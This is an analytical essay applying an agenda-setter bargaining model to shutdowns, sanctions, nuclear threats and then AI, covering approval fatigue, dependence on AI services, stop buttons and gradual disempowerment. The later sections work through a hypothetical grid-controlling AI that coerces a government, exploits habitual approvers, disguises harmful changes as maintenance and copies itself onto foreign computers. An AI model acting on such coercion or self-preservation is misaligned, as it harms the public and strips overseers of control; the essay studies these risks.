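Republicans used the debt limit as leverage again in 2023. Private forecasters thought the Treasury might be down to about $25 billion in early June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions*. The law that suspended the limit on June 3 also capped spending and took back unspent money.

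### What the recent shutdowns won

In autumn 2025, Senate Democrats refused to pass a short-term spending bill unless it extended a tax credit due to expire at the end of the year. *Trump signs government funding bill, ending record 43-day shutdown* (Freking, Cappelletti and Brown, 2025) describes unpaid federal workers, stranded travelers and long lines at food banks during the shutdown that followed. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost the economy $11 billion, according to Axios' *Economy could lose $14 billion from prolonged government shutdown, CBO warns* (2025).

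President Trump made the fallback worse by canceling projects and trying to fire federal workers, to pressure Democrats into giving up their demand. Eight senators then broke ranks with the Democrats and made a deal that reversed the firings, guaranteed back pay and protected food assistance for the rest of the budget year. But reversing the firings only undid a change made during the shutdown. The Democrats got a promise of a vote on the tax credit.

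The Senate held that vote in December and rejected the extension, according to Axios' *Senate rejects rival Obamacare bills* (2025). The House passed a three-year extension in January 2026, but CBS News reported that the outcome depended on the Republican-controlled Senate. In October, KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026) still described the credits as expired. The shutdown did not win Democrats the extension, though it may have helped them make health costs an election issue.

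The next long shutdown hurt agencies other than the ones Democrats wanted to reform. After federal officers killed two US citizens in Minneapolis in January 2026, Democrats demanded reforms such as a ban on face masks for immigration agents and a warrant requirement for some arrests. The parties could not agree, and funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed on February 14. But a 2025 law had already given the department's two immigration enforcement agencies tens of billions of dollars, so their agents kept getting paid while the Coast Guard, airport security and disaster relief struggled, according to CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown*.

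Republicans who wanted to protect immigration enforcement therefore lost little by refusing. States Newsroom's *Three shutdowns later, Trump signs bill that finishes funding the government* (2026) reports that Congress eventually funded the rest of the department and left out the two agencies. The Democrats' use of their veto had given Republicans a reason to bypass it, and they funded the two agencies separately through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. ABC News' *House passes $70 billion immigration enforcement bill* (2026) reports that the money would last for the rest of Trump's term. Speaker Mike Johnson boasted that Democrats would be unable to defund the agencies in this Congress or the next.

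Forty-one senators can stop an ordinary spending bill, but they cannot extend a tax credit or change the rules for immigration agents. Those changes need majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Each of the three long shutdowns in the table stopped much of the government's work, but none produced the main concession sought. "Government shutdowns don't work," Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, said in 2025.

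Federal funding is due to run out again on December 11, 2026. Four senators want any short-term funding bill to bar spending on the war with Iran, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). But Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, does not support forcing a shutdown.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

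Sanctions are usually hard to impose through the UN Security Council because any of its five permanent members can veto them, and the fallback is no sanctions. Resolution 2231 endorsed a 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program in return for the lifting of earlier sanctions, and it reversed the fallback. If a country in the deal told the Council that Iran was seriously violating it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted.

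Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions even if every other member of the Council objected. This rule, known as *snapback*, turned the power to block into the power to produce an outcome, because the fallback was the outcome a country using the rule would want.

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day countdown to renewed sanctions on August 28, 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with international inspectors. The three European countries offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran reached an agreement with the inspectors' agency on September 9, but the Europeans thought it fell short.

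On September 19, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted yes, nine voted no and two abstained. Since a resolution needs nine yes votes, this one would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got only four votes on September 26, and the sanctions returned the next day.

The rule could restore sanctions but could not make Iran comply. Iran later abandoned its September agreement on inspections. A year after the sanctions returned, the British ambassador told the UN General Assembly that inspectors still could not verify the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) also reports that Iran was denying inspectors access to key facilities.

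Iran may have had little to gain by agreeing. The United States had restored its own heavy sanctions in 2018, so the UN sanctions added less to Iran's losses than they would have otherwise. The European offer would also have left the threat in place after six months. Since then, the United States has gone to war with Iran, so it is hard to say what the sanctions alone have achieved.

Even the UN sanctions on Iran depend on what other countries do. Russia and China hold that the sanctions are no longer in force. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. Eleven Security Council members had voted for it. This time the fallback was that the mandate would expire, so the veto helped the countries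 that opposed the sanctions.

The Council had already lacked a working panel for the past year because its members could not agree on whom to appoint. Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on October 18, 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by October 2026 the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body.

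### Do nuclear weapons help countries get their way?

Military threats provide many more cases. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) introduced a dataset of cases in which one country demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Researchers had previously paid much more attention to deterrence than to compellent threats like these.

Nuclear war is about the worst fallback a country can threaten. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) used the dataset to test whether nuclear-armed countries compel others more successfully and found that they do not. The figures are in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book. A threat counted as a success if the target met the demands without the threatener having to use force.

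| | Nuclear-armed countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Threats (approximate) | 50 | 160 |
| Successes (approximate for other countries) | 10 | 51 |
| Success rate | 20% | 32% |

The review gives the total of 210 threats, the ten successful threats by nuclear-armed countries and the two success rates. The other numbers are calculated from these. With so few cases, the 12-point gap could be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats the threats as independent gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The figures show no sign of a nuclear advantage, but they don't establish that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Nuclear-armed countries also did no better when the target had no nuclear weapons.

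Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a country cannot use a nuclear bomb to take over a disputed province intact, and that using one to punish a refusal could bring retaliation, diplomatic isolation or both. In "Standoffs", a chapter of their book, they argue that when the threatener's own survival is not at stake, carrying out a nuclear threat would harm the threatener too much for the threat to be credible.

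Matthew Kroenig reached an apparently opposite conclusion in the same issue of *International Organization* as Sechser and Fuhrmann's article. CNAS (2014) discusses the two together. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 52 observations of one nuclear-armed country facing another in a crisis and found that the country with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a post on the Duck of Minerva blog, he called the finding "strong and unambiguous" and said that it survived many statistical tests.

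Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had earlier found that nuclear-armed countries were more likely to prevail in crises against non-nuclear countries. This does not directly contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings, because a country can prevail in a crisis by keeping what it already has. Some of the advantage may therefore come from deterrence.

The result can also depend on how researchers classify a crisis. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* describes Beardsley's objection that Sechser and Fuhrmann's choice of which country to call the challenger may be arbitrary. In his example, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, so the outcome counts as a success for American compellence. But the Soviet Union had put the missiles there, so one could also call it the challenger and treat the American response as a defense. The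 data include only ten nuclear successes, so reclassifying a few cases would change the success rate considerably.

### The size of the demand

A success rate doesn't measure how much the threatener asked for. Another Duck of Minerva post gives an example in which strong countries demand 90 percent of what is in dispute and weak countries demand 30 percent. Targets accept half the demands in each group, so the success rates are the same, but strong countries win an average of 45 percent of what is in dispute through their demands and weak countries win 15 percent.

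In the setter model, too, a worse fallback lets the setter ask for more while the vetoer still accepts every time. Nuclear-armed countries might likewise use their advantage to demand more rather than to succeed more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison can't rule this out unless the demands were of similar size.

In the Cuban crisis, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but not that it abandon its ally. The United States also pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union could therefore comply without giving up Cuba's government. War would have been disastrous for the United States too, so a threat can work even when carrying it out would badly hurt the side making it, especially when both sides fear that events may get out of control.

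A target may also give in because it wrongly believes that doing so will end the threat. In 1938, Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to surrender its border region, the Sudetenland, after Hitler said that it was his last territorial demand in Europe. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later. Britain then promised to defend Poland, which refused Germany's demands in 1939. Because Hitler had broken his first promise, it was harder for him to win concessions with a second one.

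### Threats that leave no record

A dataset of explicit threats omits the cases where nobody needed to make a threat. Suppose a strong country and a weak country each have 100 disputes with their neighbors.

| | Strong country | Weak country |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor gives way before any threat | 60 | 0 |
| Country makes a threat and succeeds | 8 | 16 |
| Country makes a threat and fails | 32 | 34 |
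| Country drops the matter | 0 | 50 |
| Success rate of its threats | 20% | 32% |
| Disputes in which it gets its way | 68 | 16 |

The strong country's threats succeed less often than the weak country's because the neighbors most afraid of it have already given in. The rest are unusually determined or doubt that it will act. The two countries' success rates match those of nuclear-armed and other countries in Sechser's data, although the strong country gets its way more than four times as often as the weak one. Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, because the weak country never makes the 50 threats it expects to fail.

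Sechser and Fuhrmann report that their result holds after they account for possible selection effects, but any such correction depends on assumptions about disputes that never produced a threat. Countries also choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and those with ambitious aims or dangerous neighbors are more likely to do so. This second kind of selection is raised in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable as a potentially more powerful source of bias.

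In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser try to deal with the problem by separating two kinds of nuclear threat. They argue that when both sides could have backed out of a crisis earlier, those that stayed in were probably well matched, so the size of their arsenals is a poor predictor of who will win. But when a threat takes the target by surprise, the target has had no chance to back out, so a large nuclear advantage should help the threatener. An earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), finds that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 percent of the time and that the successes generally fit this pattern.

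Selection also complicates the comparison between shutdowns and the debt limit. A shutdown happens only if neither side gives in by the deadline, so a list of shutdowns leaves out every spending fight in which the threat alone made one side give in. The debt-limit deals of 2011 and 2023, by contrast, were concessions made before the fallback took effect. Cole may be right that shutdowns rarely win their stated objective, but that doesn't show how often the threat of a shutdown succeeds.

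## How far AI systems now draft the options, and what doing without them would cost

In the setter model, a proposer is powerful if nobody else can make a proposal and refusing would leave the others badly off. Data from 2026 roughly show how far each condition holds for AI systems. Most of the data on drafting and approval come from software development, where people now routinely approve work written by AI.

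### Drafting on instruction and choosing the options

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI generates 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

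Elsewhere, AI writes a smaller share of new code. The 47 percent in Cross (2026), *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, comes from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In early 2026, DX, which collects data on software teams, asked developers at more than 500 organizations to estimate the share, and their average estimate was about 30 percent.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that the share of code written by AIs is a poor measure of automation. Nobody knows how to convert that share into a gain in engineers' speed, and it depends on whether one counts small scripts that people run once.

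They are an even poorer measure of proposal power. A programmer who tells an agent to fix a broken export button has chosen the goal, and can ask for changes, try another model or write the fix by hand. The programmer is closer to a legislature that can amend a bill than to voters facing a single budget. The agent would be more like a setter if it decided which problems to work on, or which solutions the programmer heard about.

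Anthropic's data suggest that people still mostly choose the problems. In April 2026 the company published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

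AI is getting better at choosing a direction too. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent a work session off course, and asked several models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Because the test covered only moments when the researcher chose badly, and another Claude model did the judging, the increase is more informative than either percentage. If people come to expect better suggestions from the AI than from themselves, they have less reason to look for alternatives.

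An agent can also narrow the options without choosing the goal. Suppose an engineer whose ideal point is 50 asks how to speed up a slow network, and the agent presents solutions at 70 and 90. The engineer picks 70, although a solution at 50 exists. Asking for more options, or asking another model, would remove the agent's advantage, but the engineer would do so only if they suspected that an option was missing.

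None of these figures shows how much of a government's or a court's work AI drafts, or how often officials accept the drafts.

### Approvers who cannot judge what they approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran certain commands. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. A high approval rate does not by itself show that a veto is weak, since most of the commands were probably safe, and a setter who anticipates refusals makes proposals that pass.

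Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one approval request in each session with a request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify a new default in which an automated check replaces most approval requests. But the decline over a session suggests that people stop reading requests when they have to approve too many.

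The setter model assumes the vetoer can tell whether a proposal is better than the fallback. Take a vetoer at 50, a setter at 80 and a fallback of 40. A vetoer with perfect judgment would accept nothing above 60. Now suppose the vetoer approves by habit and notices that a proposal is too high only 14 percent of the time. A setter that proposes 80 gets it 86 percent of the time and gets the fallback otherwise. On average, the outcome is 5.6 points from the setter's ideal, compared with 20 if it had proposed 60. Proposing 80 is better for the setter than proposing 60 as long as the vetoer notices less than half the time.

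A vetoer who expected this could reject every proposal they did not understand, but they would also lose good ones, as in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. Approving by habit makes more sense when most proposals are good, which is also when a rare bad one is most likely to get through. In Anthropic's test, the researchers had planted the bad command, so the result concerns people's attention, not Claude's intentions.

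Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47 percent said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. In those organizations, the agent that proposes a change also does part of the vetoer's job. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that review is a problem.

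Human reviewers still push back, however. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The extra review kept firms from turning all their productivity gains into finished software, which gives them a reason to review less. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes.

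### What happens when the service stops

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all had outages. Such failures are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and counted 93 minutes during which all three had problems. That figure may overstate the disruption. OpenAI put in a fix for its first fault after about 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), although errors returned later, and only some users lost access.

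Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its Memphis computing center that also affected companies renting computing power there. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but rival services can share suppliers, so they may be less independent than they look. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world.

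An interruption of an hour or two mostly delays work, but Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted about a month. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore studied how the stock market valued Italian firms during the ban, and Washington University reports that they found the ban had hurt productivity. But share prices reflect what investors think a ban will cost, which may differ from how much work firms lose. AI has also become far more capable since then, and firms use it for much more.

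*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, half of them engineering and science students, who agreed to go without the models for four working days. They postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. One student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Some participants also found that colleagues gave better help than the model, and several understood their work better because they had to reason it through themselves.

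This small study suggests that the loss, *L* in the earlier formula, is modest for work that can wait a few days. The participants knew they would soon have their models back. If they went without them for longer, they would have to do the postponed work by hand, but they would also have time to relearn how.

### Skills that fade with use

Using AI may make the fallback worse by weakening the skills people would need without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with randomized experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In one, about half the participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had had access to the model solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for those who had not.

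An earlier version of the experiment produced a larger gap, 57 versus 74 percent, but it excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and a weak participant with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The later version used a pretest without AI, so its 6-point gap is more trustworthy. Most of the decline was among people who said they had asked for answers directly. They solved 65 percent, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, though people chose how to use the model.

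The session lasted about 15 minutes and participants earned nothing for correct answers, so the experiment cannot show what years of use would do to a professional. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study closer to real work, in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance. Liu and colleagues group that study with largely correlational evidence, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

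An organization may not notice that its fallback, having staff work without AI, is getting worse. Wu, Belem and Fu's *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in logic-puzzle experiments that people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judged staff by their assisted work would therefore expect too much of them in an outage.

Even engineers who had kept all their skills could not do as much by hand as they now do with AI. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this overstates their gain in productivity. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Without AI, engineers would get much less done and might have to maintain a large amount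 of code that none of them had written.

### Rival providers and open-weight models

Losing one AI service is much less serious than losing AI altogether, because a customer can move to a rival or to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The model's developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have.

Sebastian Raschka, in December 2026, and the research group Epoch AI, in October, both found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only months.

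| What the user loses | Best remaining option | What that option costs |
|---|---|---|
| One company's model | A rival's model | Time to switch, and perhaps some quality |
| All closed models | An open-weight model | Some months of progress, plus computers to run it |
| All AI | People working by hand | Slower work, and some tasks that nobody can do at the same scale |

*L* depends on more than the gap in months. If the models of a few months ago could already handle a company's invoices, the company loses almost nothing by going back to one that good. A bank defending its network against attackers who use the newest models may lose a great deal from the same gap. The gap is an even weaker guide to *L* for a system that runs machinery or holds years of a company's records, since a substitute would also need access to the machinery and the records.

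Switching also takes preparation. Ticong notes that software built around one provider's model switches to another automatically only if engineers have set it up to do so, and recommends testing the backup by temporarily removing the main model. In the setter model, a company that prepares this way is a vetoer improving its own fallback. A company that has run its invoices on a second model for a day has a smaller *L* than one that has only signed a contract for that model.

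Having several providers also gives customers competing proposals, which help most when the providers do not all want more than the customer does.

### What a stop button is worth

Microsoft wants people to be able to stop its AI models. It drafted a code of conduct to that effect in 2026, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for the same thing.

A stop button is a veto, so its value depends on what happens after someone presses it. Suppose a hospital has an agent move its appointments from an old computer system to a new one.

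| When the hospital stops the agent | What it has left |
|---|---|
| Before the move begins | The old system, in working order |
| Halfway through | Some appointments in each system |
| After the agent has deleted the old system | A new system that only the agent knows how to run |

The button works equally well in all three cases, and the hospital always has the right to press it. But pressing it causes almost no disruption at first and a great deal by the end. If the hospital keeps the old system running until its staff have learned the new one, stopping causes little disruption at any stage.

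A rule that an AI must accept being stopped would secure the blocking power that the setter model assumes, since a veto has no effect if the other side ignores it. The hospital would still have to decide what to do about its appointments. A stop button doesn't give anyone directive power either, because a manager who halts an agent for doing a job badly still needs someone else who can do it properly.

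### When institutions need people less

People also have power over institutions because the institutions need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this power away without a sudden takeover or AI systems coordinating to seek power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies, cultures and states serving human interests. People do so deliberately when they vote, boycott, strike and choose what to buy. They also have influence because these systems depend on them. For over a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to pay for labor, so production has also given people money to buy what they want. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security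 forces.

If AI does this work more cheaply, the dependence weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so AI becomes harder to do without, even before it can do those jobs. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture. People might be richer than today but have less and less say. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

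A strike shows how this affects bargaining. Suppose a company wants to pay a wage of 20, on a scale where 100 is the highest wage anyone would consider, and the union makes a single demand. If a strike would cost the company the equivalent of 40 points, the union can get up to 60. If AI can do most of the work, so that a strike costs the company only 10, the union can get up to 30. Once AI can do all of the work, a strike costs the company nothing and the wage is 20. The workers still have the right to strike, but striking now hurts only them.

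*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore describes a decline in people's power to refuse, not an agenda setter. No AI in the argument has to make a proposal, threaten anyone or use a fallback to pressure people, and the people who lose influence may never face a yes-or-no choice. The paper gives no reason to think that a particular AI could extract a particular concession, since that would take an AI that makes demands. It does suggest that people facing such an AI might have less to bargain with than they do now.

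One reply is that influence does not always depend on labor. Retired people vote and own property although nobody needs their work, and courts enforce their rights. While governments still depend on human workers, citizens could use such rights to tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these rights have lasted in societies that needed most of their people, and that nobody has seen what happens to them when a state needs almost none of its people. That is a fair reason for doubt, but not evidence that the rights would disappear.

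In another reply, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) question whether losing a role means losing control. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could stop doing most of the work, or even stop controlling AI systems directly, and still control what they care about, such as having enough food. The paper builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* and does not reject it. Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts a supply chain that nobody can then repair. Their definition makes a claim that people have lost control easier to check, because one can look at whether people can still get what they want instead of at their share of the work.

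The evidence on code review supports a more limited objection. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, AI agents made human reviewers scarcer, which should for now make those reviewers more valuable. It is unclear whether firms will respond by training more reviewers or by handing the reviews to AI, as nearly half of the respondents in Kerner's survey say their organizations already do. Competition between AI providers gives customers better alternatives, but the customers also compete with each other, which pushes each of them to check less of what the AI proposes.

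## Could an AI that controls the fallback dictate terms?

Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid, and has done it so well for so long that few engineers could still do it by hand. The AI cuts off the supply and says it will restore power only if the government builds it a large new data center. Months without electricity would kill many people, while a data center would only cost money, so the government agrees.

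The AI in this argument can dictate terms without an army, votes or legal authority because it makes the only proposal and, unlike the Oregon school boards, also decides what happens if people refuse. It can make the fallback bad enough that people prefer the AI's favorite terms to refusing.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, described this kind of dependence well before AI wrote most of anyone's code. In one scenario, AIs take over gradually as companies and governments hand them functions, until AIs make all the decisions. In another, an AI officially only advises a company, but nobody dares to go against its advice. Sotala also introduced the term *major strategic advantage* for enough power to cause a global catastrophe, one that might kill ten million people or more. This is a lower bar than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's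 earlier term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means enough power to dominate the world completely.

In the setter model, Sotala's term describes how bad an AI could make the fallback, not what the AI could get people to do by threatening it. Nuclear-armed countries can also kill ten million people, but their threats don't appear to succeed more often than other countries' threats.

### What a loss of 30 can buy

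Suppose the blackout does 3 points of harm a week and engineers would need ten weeks to restore the supply without the AI. Refusing then costs people 30, which is *L*. Let *D* be what the demand would cost them if the AI kept its word afterwards. They accept if

*D* ≤ *L*.

They count the data center as a loss of 20, so they build it. If the AI instead demands permanent control of the government, which they count as a loss of 60, they refuse and sit out the ten weeks.

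This assumes that people fully believe the AI. If *b* is again the chance of a blackout after they refuse and *a* the chance of one after they comply, they accept only if

*D* ≤ (*b* − *a*)*L*.

| Chance of a blackout if people refuse | Chance of a blackout if they comply | Costliest demand they will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30 |
| 80% | 0 | 24 |
| 80% | 20% | 18 |
| 100% | 50% | 15 |

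With the fairly modest doubts in the third row, the AI doesn't even get its data center.

Doubts about whether complying would prevent the harm matter most when the AI demands permanent control. Once people had handed over control, they could not stop the AI from causing a blackout or something worse, so complying would make them little safer. If it reduced the chance of the threatened harm only from 100 to 94 percent, the AI would have to threaten a loss of 1,000 to get people to accept a loss of 60. Ten weeks without electricity is not that large a loss, though the death of nearly everyone might be.

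### What the AI would need

Unlike a school board, the grid AI has no legal right to be the only proposer. The government can counter with its own offer, such as a smaller data center that costs 5, and the AI gets 20 only if people believe it will ignore every counteroffer. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. For example, if people could inspect an AI's program, they might see that it would ignore counteroffers. They might also see that it would leave the grid alone once it had what it asked for, which would make them willing to pay more.

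The AI also needs people to lack a substitute for long enough. If engineers practiced running the grid by hand and could restore it in five weeks, *L* would fall to 15 and the AI's demand for the data center would fail.

The AI also has to survive the blackout. Its computers need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and power stations need fuel and crews. It could keep its own data center supplied while everyone else went without, but people could cut the cable. Suppose it has backup power for four weeks and would rather restore the supply than shut down. People would then lose at most 12 points from the blackout, so they would refuse to give up 20. If the AI would rather shut down than give way, they face the full ten weeks of blackout.

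An AI that could do without people would have less reason to bargain with them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a "Goldilocks zone" for AIs that try to control people. A weaker AI could not control them, and a much stronger one would neither need their work nor be threatened by their interference. AI may pass through this zone as it gradually improves. But Bales also considers that the zone might not exist, because any AI able to control people might be too capable to need them. The grid AI is in the zone only while it cannot build its own data center.

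The AI must also be able to tell whether people have complied. It could easily see whether they had built a data center, but it would be much harder to check whether they had stopped developing its replacement, since engineers could continue in secret. People might therefore agree to stop and give up very little. Punishing people on suspicion would weaken the AI's threat, because those who complied might be punished anyway. If the AI wrongly punished compliance 40 percent of the time, the most it could get from people would be 18.

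### Small demands and hidden costs

An AI that can't get 60 at once might ask for 20 three times. A blackout would lose people 30, so those who consider only the current demand will grant all three and lose 60. Refusing the first would limit their loss to 30, assuming that engineers would replace the AI during the blackout and it could make no more demands. People who foresee all three demands will refuse the first. They know they would grant the third, so granting the second would lose them 40 over the last two, which is worse than a blackout. They would therefore refuse the second, and granting the first would only add 20 to the 30 they would lose in the blackout.

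A series of demands is more dangerous when the concessions raise *L*. Suppose the AI first asks people to scrap the grid's manual controls. This leaves them worse off by 20, and restoring the supply without the AI would now take twenty weeks instead of ten. That raises *L* to 60, so the AI can get the control over the government that people would have refused before, provided they believe its promises.

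Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), identifies two disputes of this kind: whether people may switch an AI off and whether an AI may improve itself. A compromise doesn't solve the problem, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI. Countries have similar trouble dividing high ground or other territory that would help its owner win the next war.

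People may also misjudge how bad the fallback would be. A government that expects the blackout to last 25 weeks will give up 60 to avoid it, even if engineers could restore the supply in ten weeks. Oregon voters made a similar mistake when they overlooked the state aid that would have continued after a defeat. A government can also make the opposite mistake. If it expects only a five-week blackout, it will refuse to build the data center and lose 30 instead of 20.

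The AI might also disguise a demand that would cause a loss of 60 as one that would cause a loss of 20. If it asks for a change to the grid's software, the officials approving it may not understand what they are giving up. But an AI that can do this hardly needs a threat, because it could submit the same change as routine maintenance.

The AI could even act first, without making a proposal, threat or promise, and leave people to decide whether to undo what it has done. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, show that the best bargaining strategy may be to create a fait accompli, even at some risk of war. Suppose the AI copies itself onto a rival country's computers. If people would lose 20 by living with the copy and 30 by removing it, they will leave it there.

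### Coercion, trade or war

Bales distinguishes two meanings of power that arguments about AI takeover often conflate. *Power over* people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Power to* is the ability to do a broad range of things. Someone who finds a cure for cancer gains *power to* through the money it brings, and patients gain it by becoming healthier. So people won't necessarily lose power if AIs become very capable.

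An AI that successfully threatens people has power over them. But it could also leave them worse off by taking land, energy and other resources for itself. Since this requires nobody's agreement, the setter model does not cover it.

Bales expects the outcome to depend largely on how ambitious AIs are. An AI whose goals concern a small, short-term task needs few resources and has little reason to control society, while one whose goals cover the distant future on a vast scale might want everything it can get. In the example, a blackout is enough to get the sort of thing a modest AI would want, but not what a very ambitious one would.

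Even an ambitious AI might do better by paying people than by threatening them. Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against force, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with rival AIs. Bales considers the existing arguments for the most radical forms of human disempowerment speculative and the question unsettled.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to make trade more attractive by giving AIs basic private-law rights. An AI that earned a good income from its contracts would have more to lose by carrying out a threat. Salib and Goldstein don't consider this a complete solution. It could have the opposite effect in a crisis, because an AI with its own property might be able to hold out for longer.

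Goldstein's paper on war applies a standard model from international relations, in which two sides can either divide a set of resources or fight over them. Suppose an AI and humanity are equally likely to win a war, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any division between 40:60 and 60:40 to war. If the AI could make a single final offer, it would take 60 percent. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it could take 92 percent.

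Goldstein thinks the two sides might well fail to reach such a deal. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 64 percent, and no division can satisfy both. Disagreements like this are likely because test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Some people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

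The other main obstacle is that AIs keep improving. An AI that accepts a fair division today may be able to demand a larger share next year. People who expect this may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. An AI that tried to dictate terms might therefore provoke a war instead of getting its way.

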